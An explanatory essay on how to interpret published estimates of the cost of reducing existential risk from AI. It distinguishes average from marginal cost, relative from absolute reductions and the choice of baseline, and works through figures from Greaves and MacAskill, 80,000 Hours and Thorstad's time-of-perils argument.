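# Average and marginal, absolute and relative: how to read claims about the cost of reducing AI risk

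## What does a claim about the cost of reducing AI risk say?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some AI researchers, philosophers and economists think that advanced AI could cause one, and a few of them have tried to estimate the cost of making that less likely. They usually state how many dollars or researchers it would take to lower the probability by a given amount. The published estimates differ by factors of hundreds or more, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they calculate and report the figures differently. Two people can agree on every fact about a research field and still publish very different figures, because one divides the field's total effect by its total budget while the other estimates the effect of the next dollar, or because one states the reduction as a share of the existing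 risk and the other states it in percentage points.

Suppose that a field of AI safety research spends $10 billion in total and lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century from 20% to 18%. The field has already taken up its best projects, so a further $1 billion would lower the probability by only a little over 0.04 percentage points.

None of these numbers describes the real world, where the field is much smaller. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million.

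### The parts of a claim

A complete claim includes a cost and the resulting fall in the probability of a catastrophe. The fall means little unless readers also know which catastrophe it refers to, what period it covers, and what it is measured against. Published claims often leave out one or two of these details.

The cost can be given in money or in people, and either can be converted into the other. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, multiplies a headcount by a guessed cost per person ($70,000 to $150,000 a year) and by a guessed career length so far (three to seven years). A yearly cost also needs a duration, which a claim may leave out. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum essay, discusses an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year could reduce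 AI risk by 1%. The estimate doesn't specify for how long, so the essay assumes 30 years, which makes the total $3 billion. It is also unclear whether the 1% means a percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. The essay favours the second reading and borrows a 10% baseline from the philosopher Toby Ord, so the $3 billion would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%. On the first reading, the same money would reduce it from 10% to 9%, a reduction ten times as large.

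Definitions of the catastrophe vary too. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows Ord and includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. NunoSempere considers only extinction, for simplicity. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a question on an effective altruism (EA) forum, sets the threshold at a permanent loss of more than half of the future's potential value. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds no uniform usage even among scholars. The popular word "doom" is looser still. Some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

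People sometimes quote an estimate made under one of these definitions as if it were made under another. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century covers existential risk in his broad sense, from all causes combined. A lecture on the website of the Australian Treasury (2026) gives the same 1 in 6 as the odds of human extinction. Extinction is the narrower event, so its probability ought to be lower.

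The period matters because risk accumulates. If the risk in each century is r, the risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* uses this relation against careless claims about the very long run. A risk of 1% a century comes to nearly 10% over ten centuries and about 63% over a hundred. A cut in this century's risk is therefore smaller when measured over all time. The invented field raises the chance of getting through this century from 80% to 82%. If humanity's chance of surviving everything afterwards is 50%, the field raises the chance of surviving for good from 40% to 41%, a gain of one percentage point instead of two.

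The last part of the claim is the comparison. A commenter under *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* writes it as the risk in a world without the research community minus the risk in our world. The two terms are easy to mix up. An expert who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is presumably describing our world, including the safety work the expert expects to happen. In the example, that expert's answer is 18%, while the 20% is the risk in a hypothetical world without the field. The comparison also depends on which spending is being evaluated. The whole field is compared with a world that has no field, while the next $1 billion is compared with a world in which the field spends its $10 billion and no more.

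### Four true headlines

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 20% to 18% is 2 points. Most single projects would change the probability by far less, so funders tend to use basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 1 in 10,000. Some writers use a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe; 100 microdooms make a basis point. The name is modeled on "micromort", a term the engineer Ronald Howard coined in 1980 for a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Running a marathon carries a risk of seven micromorts, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*.

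The invented field's 2 points are 200 basis points, or 20,000 microdooms. All of these headlines about it are true:

| Headline | Arithmetic | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Cuts the risk by 10%" | 2 points out of 20 | Relative reduction |
| "Cuts the risk by 2 points" | 20% minus 18% | Absolute reduction |
| "$50 million per basis point" | $10 billion ÷ 200 | Average cost |
| "About $240 million per basis point" | $1 billion ÷ a little over 4 | Marginal cost, for the next $1 billion |

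An absolute reduction is the fall in the probability itself. A relative reduction is the share of the baseline risk (the risk without the work) that the work removes. Multiplying the relative reduction by the baseline gives the absolute reduction, so removing 10% of a 20% risk lowers it by 2 percentage points. A reader who has only the relative reduction can't make this conversion. A journalist who means 2 percentage points may well write "2%", which a careful reader could take as 2% of the 20%, or 0.4 points.

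Medicine has long had this problem. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of mammography. "Reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" and "one fewer death among 1,000 women" describe the same data, but the first sounds much better. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, reports research in which relative figures magnified people's perceptions of risk and lowered their understanding.

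Average cost-effectiveness is the total reduction in risk divided by all the money or people that produced it. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the reduction that one more dollar or person adds, given what others have already committed. The two differ when returns diminish, meaning each further dollar achieves less than the one before, and the example's figure for the next $1 billion assumes that returns diminish steeply. A donor with $1 billion who reads "$50 million per basis point" will expect to buy 20 basis points but, in the example, will get about 4.

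Health economists face the same problem in screening programmes. A programme starts with the men at highest risk of prostate cancer, then lowers its threshold to include men at lower risk. *Interpreting cost-effectiveness ratios in a cost-effectiveness analysis of risk-tailored prostate screening* objects to an analysis that divided total cost by total benefit at each lower threshold, because the good results among the first men hide how little the men added later gain.

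Asteroid defence supplies a more extreme case, and one that concerns extinction. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), look at NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. On their main estimate of how many people the future could hold, every $100 of the survey was worth 500 million future lives. The remaining search for the very largest asteroids, at up to $1.2 billion, comes to 300,000 lives per $100 on the same estimate. That is still a bargain by their lights, but anyone who priced the remaining search at the survey's past average would overrate it more than a thousandfold. (Most of the danger had gone by then, so there was much less left to buy.)

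The two distinctions are independent. The effect of the next $1 billion in the example can also be stated in relative terms, as about 0.2% of the remaining 18%. So "relative" does not imply "average", and a claim can be clear about one distinction but vague about the other.

### Who makes these claims, and why

Philosophers use claims about the cost of reducing AI risk to argue about priorities. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether society has any option that would benefit the far future more than malaria bed nets benefit people now. They estimate that bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100, or one life per $4,000. Work on AI is one of the options they consider. Very rough numbers are enough for this kind of argument if the gap between the options is sufficiently large.

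Funders need a bar for grants. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* supports projects that cut existential risk by one basis point for about $100 million, leans weakly against funding them at about $1 billion, and opposes it far above $10 billion. Asked whether these figures were for current margins, its writer replied that they concerned "marginal willingness to spend, not an assessment of absolute impact so far". NunoSempere, writing for SoGive, which advises donors, proposed one threshold at which a funder should be enthusiastic and another at which a funder should decline.

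For someone choosing a career, the unit is one more person working on the problem. Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, compares safety research with starting companies and giving the money away in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*. 80,000 Hours, which advises people making such choices, describes work on the problem as "neglected and tractable" in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. That is a claim about what an extra person can do, but it doesn't give a cost.

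Economists who advise governments estimate willingness to pay, which is the most that a reduction in risk is worth to someone, not what the reduction costs. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, this value justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk. Jones has to assume how well the spending works. When he varied that assumption along with the other unknowns, the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of his simulations, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school.

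### Where the numbers come from

Every input to these claims is somebody's judgement. A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the safety work and some without, so NunoSempere lists trials as impossible. The closest practical alternative is to study an intermediate result, for instance by comparing how well people did after narrowly getting into a research fellowship or narrowly missing it. That might show whether the fellowship produces researchers, but not how much a researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe.

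The baseline is no more certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe and no historical record to use. Estimates therefore vary widely. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun says any estimate is a wild guess and considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

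The effect of the work is even harder to estimate. Greaves and MacAskill, who favor spending more, concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Hazem assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of the risk, based only on a range that a forum commenter once suggested, and says, "Nobody has measured it empirically." NunoSempere supposes that the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, on the grounds that the effect is surely not negligible but surely below 5%. SoGive's editors added a note that the true figure could be higher. The top of NunoSempere's range is 200 times the bottom, and the whole range assumes that the effect is positive. NunoSempere doubts this elsewhere in the same piece, because the community may have drawn ambitious companies into AI by advertising how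 powerful it could become.

Judgements like these are also hard to check from the outside. Hazem took the probability of catastrophe to be 0.75% and credited the figure to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. Hazem says the result is proportional to this number. Almost six weeks after publication, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate had been 25%, which is 33 times as high.

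## How much does it matter whether a reduction is relative or absolute?

Hazem's wrong baseline mattered so much only because Hazem had assumed a relative reduction. If Hazem had assumed that each doubling of research takes a fixed number of percentage points off the risk, correcting the baseline would not have changed the result. So it helps to know whether a claim describes a relative or an absolute reduction before arguing about its baseline.

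### The conversion and its error factor

The two kinds of reduction are related by

a = r × f

where r is the baseline risk, f is the relative reduction and a is the absolute reduction. The usual mistake is to read f as though it were a. A reader who does this credits the work with f when the truth is r × f, and so overstates the effect by f ÷ (r × f), which is 1/r. The size of the claimed reduction cancels out, and the cost never enters. Only the baseline matters, and the mistake gets worse as the baseline gets lower.

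| Baseline risk | What a 1% relative reduction comes to | Overstatement if read as 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points (50 basis points) | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.1 points (10 basis points) | 10 times |
| 1% | 0.01 points (1 basis point) | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 0.001 points (10 microdooms) | 1,000 times |

The opposite mistake, of reading percentage points as a share of the risk, understates the effect by the same factor.

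The misreading is easy to spot in the last two rows, because subtracting 1 point from a 1% risk would eliminate it, and a 0.1% risk is smaller than 1 point. The forum essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century and a project that costs $1 billion every year and lowers the risk "proportionately" by 1%, which it spells out as a fall from 1% to 0.99%. On these assumptions, spending $100 billion over the century reduces the risk by one basis point. Without the word "proportionately" and the before-and-after figures, a reader could conclude that the project eliminates the risk entirely.

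If a claim gives both the relative and the absolute reduction, readers can calculate the baseline, since r = a ÷ f. In the mammography example, a 25% reduction in the risk of dying means one fewer death among 1,000 women, so the baseline is 4 deaths per 1,000. Anyone who took the 25% for percentage points would overestimate the absolute reduction by a factor of 250.

### Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion

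Few published estimates for AI show all three terms, but the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* does. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise occur. This is a relative reduction, although they don't use that word there, because it is a share of the risk, so f is 1%. For r, they use a probability of at least 0.1% over the coming century. The product is 0.001%, which they call an "absolute reduction", and the cost is $10 billion per basis point.

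They chose the 0.1% to be hard to dispute. They say experts tend to put the probability at 1% to 10%, and they cite a survey of 352 AI researchers with a median of 5%. Since both of their inputs are minimums, the effect is at least 0.001%, and the cost per basis point is at most $10 billion. Someone who quotes the $10 billion as their best guess at the cost of reducing AI risk has misread them, though this is a different mistake from confusing absolute reductions with relative ones.

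The table keeps f at 1% and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline risk | Absolute reduction from $1 billion | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 points | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| 1% | 0.01 points | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| 5% | 0.05 points | $200 million | $250 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | $100 million | $125 |
| 50% | 0.5 points | $20 million | $25 |

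The last column, which is not from Greaves and MacAskill, assumes that a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive now, and it gives no weight to anyone born later. Counting 8 billion deaths is generous to AI safety work, because Greaves and MacAskill also count takeovers that leave a large population in existence, and because many people alive today will have died of something else before a catastrophe late in the century.

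The choice of row hardly matters for their own argument. Even on their smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 100 trillion, $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives, a 4,000-fold difference. With f still at 1%, the baseline risk could fall to 1 in 4 million before bed nets did as much good per dollar.

For someone who counts only people alive today, the choice of row determines whether bed nets or AI safety saves more lives per dollar. At $4,000 per life, bed nets save more if the baseline is 0.1%, and AI safety saves more if it is 1%. The break-even baseline is about 0.3%, which is below the range that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to experts but above the figure they used.

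The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has the same 0.001% but no baseline. It asks the reader to suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by that much. The sentence alone doesn't settle whether this is an absolute reduction, but the arithmetic after it does. A donor gives $10,000, which is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, and the future holds a quadrillion people in expectation. The donor's gift is then worth 100,000 lives:

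10¹⁵ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 100,000

This works only if the 0.001% is absolute. As a share of a 0.1% risk, it would have given 100 lives. (The same pages have an example about world government where the starting probability is explicit: a 1% chance that one forms this century, a 0.1% gain in well-being if it does, and a 0.1% chance that the gain lasts. A reader who disagrees with the first number can replace it.)

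The missing baseline matters to anyone who disagrees with the paper's estimate of the risk. A reader who puts the risk at 10% and has only the 2019 version will naturally keep the absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points. That makes the cost $10 billion per basis point and implies that $1 billion removes one part in 10,000 of the risk. With the 2021 version, the same reader can instead keep the relative reduction of 1%, which gives 0.1 percentage points and a cost of $100 million per basis point, a hundredth of the first figure.

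I would keep the 1%, since in 2021 that is the quantity the authors estimated, and they derived the 0.001% from it.

 That only works if the 1% still holds at the higher baseline, and it may not. The baseline is itself a product: the probability that somebody builds such an AI this century, times the probability of catastrophe if they do. Suppose one person thinks the AI is 20% likely to arrive and 50% likely to be catastrophic, for a baseline of 10%. A second person is certain that it will arrive and also gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, for a baseline of 50%. These two agree about how hard the problem is, so the same 1% can serve both. A third person thinks the AI has an even chance of arriving and that nothing could then prevent a catastrophe. This baseline is also 50%, but for the third person $1 billion of safety research buys nothing, and the last row of the table doesn't apply. (A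 higher baseline may also mean a shorter future to protect, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues.)

### The 1% from 80,000 Hours

The old estimate from 80,000 Hours, a 1% reduction in risk for another $100 million a year, doesn't make clear whether the 1% is relative or absolute. Eli Lifland, who wrote the forum essay that discusses it, had to guess that it was relative.

The organisation's other writing supports Lifland's reading. In a profile of the problem that put worldwide spending at about $10 million a year, Robert Wiblin wrote that a doubling of effort "would reduce the size of the existing risk by around 1%", which makes the 1% a share of the existing risk. He also put the risk of a serious catastrophe at between 1% and 10% over the next 100 years. If the risk were 1% and the reduction were absolute, another $10 million a year would eliminate the risk, which he is very unlikely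 to have meant.

The scoring system behind these profiles supports the same conclusion. In revising it, 80,000 Hours defined a problem's "solvability" as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. That might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for one where progress is slow. AI safety's score of 1% therefore put it among the problems where progress is slow.

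None of this quite proves what the $100 million estimate meant, because Wiblin attaches his 1% to a tenth of that amount. Both figures could follow from the same rule. If doubling the field's spending always removes 1% of the risk, that 1% costs as much as the field currently spends, so the cost rises as the field grows. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later profile from 80,000 Hours, puts spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020, so by then the same 1% would have cost another $50 million a year. But this is a guess about where the $100 million figure came from.

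Wiblin's version also leaves out how long the extra spending lasts. If it lasts the 30 years that Lifland assumed for the other figure, the total is $300 million for between 1 and 10 basis points, or $30 million to $300 million per basis point.

Lifland converted the $100 million estimate into a cost per present life saved, using 8 billion people and a baseline of 10%:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375

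If the reduction is absolute, the baseline risk drops out of the calculation, and saving a life costs $37.50. If it is relative, the cost is $37.50 ÷ r, where r is the baseline risk. Saving a life then costs $75 at a baseline of 50%, $3,750 at 1%, and $7,500 at 0.5%.

Lifland asked whether a person who gives no weight to future people should still put existential risk first. The essay's alternatives were animal welfare, at a very rough $450 for the equivalent of one human life, and global health work such as bed nets, at $4,500. At $375, AI safety is slightly more cost-effective than animal welfare and 12 times more cost-effective than global health work. Lifland treated gaps of up to one or two orders of magnitude as approximate ties, because the inputs are so uncertain, and concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people.

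At $37.50, AI safety would be 12 times better than animal welfare and 120 times better than the nets, and the second gap is too wide even for Lifland's tolerance. So the choice of reading affects the essay's conclusion as well as its decimals. The baseline does too. At 0.5%, AI safety falls behind the nets. (Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours raised a separate objection, that later dollars would buy much less than the first ones.)

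The same comparison includes a funding bar of $100 million to $1 billion for a reduction of 0.01%, which Lifland converts to between $125 and $1,250 per life. This percentage is absolute, so the calculation doesn't use a baseline risk. Reading it as a share of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 would make both costs per life six times as high. Lifland's list uses relative and absolute percentages correctly, but a reader has to follow the arithmetic to tell which is which.

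### Clear wording, tiny baselines

One estimate for pandemics avoids this ambiguity by stating that the reduction is relative. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill cite Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that spending $250 billion to strengthen healthcare systems would reduce the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century by at least "a proportional 1%". Greaves and MacAskill call the estimate very conservative, partly because $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected costs and partly because such broad spending isn't aimed specifically at preventing extinction.

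Saying "proportional" prevents the misreading, but someone still has to choose a baseline. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods, and their results range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill average the two methods with the lower results and get about 1 in 22,000. One per cent of that is 1 in 2.2 million, less than half a microdoom, so the cost is about $55 trillion per basis point.

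Lifland also assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, but used Ord's estimate of 3% for the baseline. That gives a reduction of 3 basis points, at about $83 billion each. The prices per basis point in the two calculations differ by a factor of 660.

Lifland also shortened the claim to a reduction in biorisk "by 1%". The calculation that follows treats the 1% as relative, so the shortening causes no error there, but the sentence would be ambiguous if quoted without the calculation. If the 1% is read as a full percentage point, the $250 billion comes to $2.5 billion per basis point, or 1/22,000 of the figure based on Greaves and MacAskill's baseline.

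In their asteroid example, Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next 100 years. They assume a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction, so the baseline extinction risk is 1 in 15 billion. They also assume that spotting the asteroid in advance would let people reduce this risk by "a proportional 5%", which is an absolute reduction of 1 in 300 billion.

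Reading that 5% as 5 percentage points would overstate the benefit by a factor of 15 billion. Nobody is likely to make that mistake, because everyone knows that asteroids don't pose a 5% risk of extinction. The mistake is easier to make with AI. Many informed people believe the risk is 5% or more, so a claim to have reduced it by 5 percentage points doesn't look absurd.

### Which risk is the baseline?

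A relative figure is a share of some particular risk, and claims about AI tend to switch between the risk from AI and existential risk from all causes. Suppose that AI poses a 10% risk this century, that all other causes together pose another 10%, and that the two are independent. Humanity avoids both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. The total is less than 20% because adding the two risks double-counts the 1% of cases in which both catastrophes would have happened.

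Now let safety work lower the AI risk from 10% to 9%. The chance of avoiding both becomes 0.91 × 0.9, or 81.9%, and the total risk falls to 18.1%. The work took 1 point off the AI risk but only 0.9 points off the total, because in a tenth of the cases where it prevented an AI catastrophe, something else destroyed humanity's prospects anyway. If q is the risk from everything else, the fall in the total is

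a × (1 − q)

With other risks at 50%, the same safety work would lower the total by only half a point.

The gap is wider in relative terms. The work removed 10% of the AI risk but only 4.7% of the total risk (0.9 out of 19). The headline "cut existential risk by 10%" would overstate the reduction by a factor of about two, even though the numbers behind it were correct.

On Ord's figures, the overlap between AI risk and other existential risks makes little difference. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6 and AI risk at 10%, which implies about 7% for everything else if the risks are independent. Each percentage point off the AI risk then takes about 0.93 points off the total. Applying a percentage reduction to the wrong figure matters more, because 1% of AI risk is 0.1 points, while 1% of all existential risk is 0.17 points.

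Treating the risks as independent is a simplification. A pandemic caused by a pathogen that an AI designed could count as either an AI risk or a pandemic risk, and a forecaster who counts it as both will overstate the total. Work that prevents it would then seem to reduce two risks when it reduces one.

The baseline also changes as work proceeds, so a funder who adds up the relative reductions from several projects will overstate their combined effect. Suppose ten projects in turn each remove 10% of the remaining risk, starting from 20%. Their reductions add up to 100%, but about 35% of the original risk, or 7 percentage points, remains. The first project removes 2 points and the tenth removes less than 0.8, although each is a 10% reduction. The error is tiny when the reductions are very small. Two projects that each remove 1% of the remaining risk, starting from 10%, bring it to 9.801%,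 where addition would give 9.8%.

### When nobody can look up the baseline

Suppose a patient reads in a leaflet that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by a third, but the leaflet doesn't include the baseline risk. The patient can ask a doctor how common strokes are among people of the same age, and the doctor can find out from records of earlier patients.

There are no such records for AI. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gives an overall guess of around 10% for the risk within the next 100 years, but notes that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. The error factor 1/r is 200 if the risk is 0.5% and 2 if it is 50%. Two readers who start from those two estimates could agree that a project removes 1% of the risk, convert that correctly to an absolute reduction, and get 0.005 and 0.5 percentage points.

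This weakens the case for the obvious remedy, publishing only absolute figures. In medicine, a leaflet's writer and the patient can share one measured baseline, so the absolute figure works for both. With AI, an absolute figure is the relative reduction multiplied by the writer's own baseline, and a reader with a different baseline can't undo the multiplication. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has this fault. Publishing the relative reduction and the baseline separately, as the 2021 version does, lets readers substitute their own baseline.

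Readers who can't decide on a baseline have to average several, and the result depends on which kind of average they use. Suppose someone gives equal weight to baselines of 0.5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 25%, so a project that removes 1% of the risk lowers it by 0.25 percentage points. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 5%, so the same project lowers the risk by 0.05 points. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill chose the geometric mean, reasoning that their estimates were spread over several orders of magnitude and the arithmetic mean "effectively defers to the highest estimate".

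That was the cautious choice, since it weakened their own case. But the arithmetic mean gives the correct expected reduction in risk, as long as the project removes the same share of the risk whichever baseline is true. The project might instead remove 1% of the low risk but only 0.1% of the high one, because the problem is very hard in a world with a 50% risk. The expected reduction would then drop from about 0.25 percentage points to less than 0.03.

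## Does a higher estimate of the risk make reducing it more valuable?

If the relative reduction is held fixed, the same money removes more percentage points of risk when the baseline is higher, which gives people who think the risk is high a reason to value work on it more. But a percentage point is only worth as much as the future it helps to preserve, and someone who thinks this century is very dangerous may expect the next one to be dangerous too. In that case, the work may save humanity from one catastrophe only for another to follow soon after.

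Thorstad (2022) turned this worry into a formal argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* and developed it further in *High risk, low reward*. He concludes that, under a wide range of assumptions, a higher estimate of the risk either makes no difference to the value of reducing it or lowers that value. Whether he is right depends mostly on how long the danger lasts.

### The same risk in every century

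Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. The model also assumes that every catastrophe causes extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards.

Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

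v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some work lowers this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. If humanity survives the century, it gets the century's own value, v, plus a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. An absolute reduction of a raises the chance of getting this by a, so it adds

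a × v/r

A relative reduction f is an absolute reduction of r × f. Putting that in place of a gives r × f × v/r, and the risk cancels out:

f × v

So halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Halving the 20% risk lowers the probability of extinction by ten times as much, but the future it protects is a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. A higher estimate of the risk makes an absolute reduction worth less. A reduction of one basis point is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%.

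Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to see whether pessimists can make a stronger case for reducing risk. Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, a 10% relative reduction is worth half of the present century's value at a risk of 20%, and 50 times its value at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of N, the reduction is worth 4.5 times the present century's value at the higher risk and 49,950 times at the lower. Growth makes the work more valuable at any level of risk, but it puts more of the value in remote centuries, which a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to reach.

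Lowering the risk in all future centuries at once doesn't support the pessimist's case either. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, which is a lot, but far less than the astronomical values that some philosophers claim for this work.

### A short danger followed by safety

Many pessimists think that humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and that the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

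In the simplest version, the danger lasts for this century only. Let F be the value of surviving it. An absolute reduction of a is worth a × F, and a relative reduction that removes a fraction f of the risk r is worth r × f × F. The constant-risk model gives the same formulas with F equal to v/r, so the two models differ only in whether a high risk now means the future is worth less. In the table, the risk after this century is either the same as now or 0.1% a century, in which case F is 1,000v.

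| Risk this century | 10% relative cut, same risk later | One basis point, same risk later | 10% relative cut, 0.1% later | One basis point, 0.1% later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 0.05v | 0.2v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 0.005v | 2v | 0.1v |
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.0005v | 20v | 0.1v |
| 50% | 0.1v | 0.0002v | 50v | 0.1v |

A higher estimate of the risk makes reducing it more valuable in only one of the four columns, the one where the reduction is relative and the danger lasts a short time.

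If the danger lasts for N centuries, humanity still has to survive N − 1 of them after this one. Leaving aside the value of the dangerous centuries themselves, which is small by comparison, a relative reduction is worth about

r × f × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × F

where F is now the value of the safe future that begins when the danger ends. This rises with r until r reaches 1/N, and then falls. So if the danger lasts two centuries, a higher estimate makes a relative reduction more valuable up to a risk of 50% a century. If it lasts ten centuries, the turning point is 10%, and someone who moves from 10% to 20% should value the same relative reduction less. An absolute reduction loses value as r rises whenever the danger lasts more than one century.

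Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% a century during a dangerous period and 0.1% a century afterwards, a 10% relative reduction is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for the first case, but the paper's formula and table give 16. The figure of 160 would be correct if the later risk were 0.01%.) He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

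None of this applies to someone who counts only people alive today. For them, F is the rest of those people's lives, which depends very little on the risk in later centuries, so the cost per present life saved, calculated earlier from Greaves and MacAskill's figures, falls steadily as the baseline rises. Thorstad accepts that some work may be cheap enough to justify on these grounds alone, and that his argument does little to weaken that justification.

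### Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point

The same relative reduction in risk can look much smaller when it is restated for a longer period, even within a single century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, models risk by year instead of by century and lets the effect of the work last for any length of time. In one example, the annual risk is 0.2229%, which comes to 20% over a century, and an action halves the annual risk for five years. This lowers the risk over the century from 20% to about 19.55%, so a 50% relative reduction over five years becomes a 2.2% relative reduction over a hundred.

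The difference becomes enormous over a billion years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives in total. He argued that reducing existential risk by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" would then be worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is 10⁻⁸, or a hundredth of a microdoom, and 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ is 100 million.

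Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants that this isn't strictly false but calls it misleading. Bostrom's sum needs an absolute reduction in cumulative risk, meaning the risk that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years. To reduce that by 10⁻⁸, humanity must end up with at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the whole time. A billion years is ten million centuries, so at a constant risk r per century

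(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

Thorstad's solution is a risk of about 1.6 in a million per century. (The exact answer is nearer 1.8, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Many of the people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. By Thorstad's reckoning, the "mere" millionth of a percentage point therefore requires a risk about 100,000 times lower than that in every century for a billion years, and nobody alive now controls most of those centuries.

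Measuring risk reduction in absolute terms obscures how much this requires. Cutting the risk per century from 20% to 2% removes 18 percentage points, and cutting it from there to nearly zero removes only 2 more. But in the constant-risk model, the future is worth 49 centuries if the risk stays at 2%, and more than half a million centuries if it stays at 1.8 in a million.

The charge succeeds if the risk really is constant. At 20% a century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years has about 969,000 zeros after the decimal point, and eliminating this century's risk would multiply that chance by only 1.25. Since v is a billion lives and v/r is five billion, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a × v/r, or just 50 lives. But if the danger ends with this century, the same a raises the chance of lasting a billion years by almost 10⁻⁸, and Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives, two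 million times as many, is about right.

### Is the danger short?

Readers raised this objection when Eevee and Thorstad (2023) posted a version of the argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, on an effective altruism forum. One of them, Joe Benton, gave substantial credence to a fairly short period of high risk followed by a much longer and safer one. Benton modelled ten dangerous centuries and an intervention that removes one part in 100 million of this century's risk, then divided the result by 20 to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. With illustrative inputs of a 20% risk in each dangerous century and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives afterwards, the intervention saves about 2.7 million lives in expectation, or 130,000 after the division. Both figures are far below 100 million, but very large for so small a change in risk.

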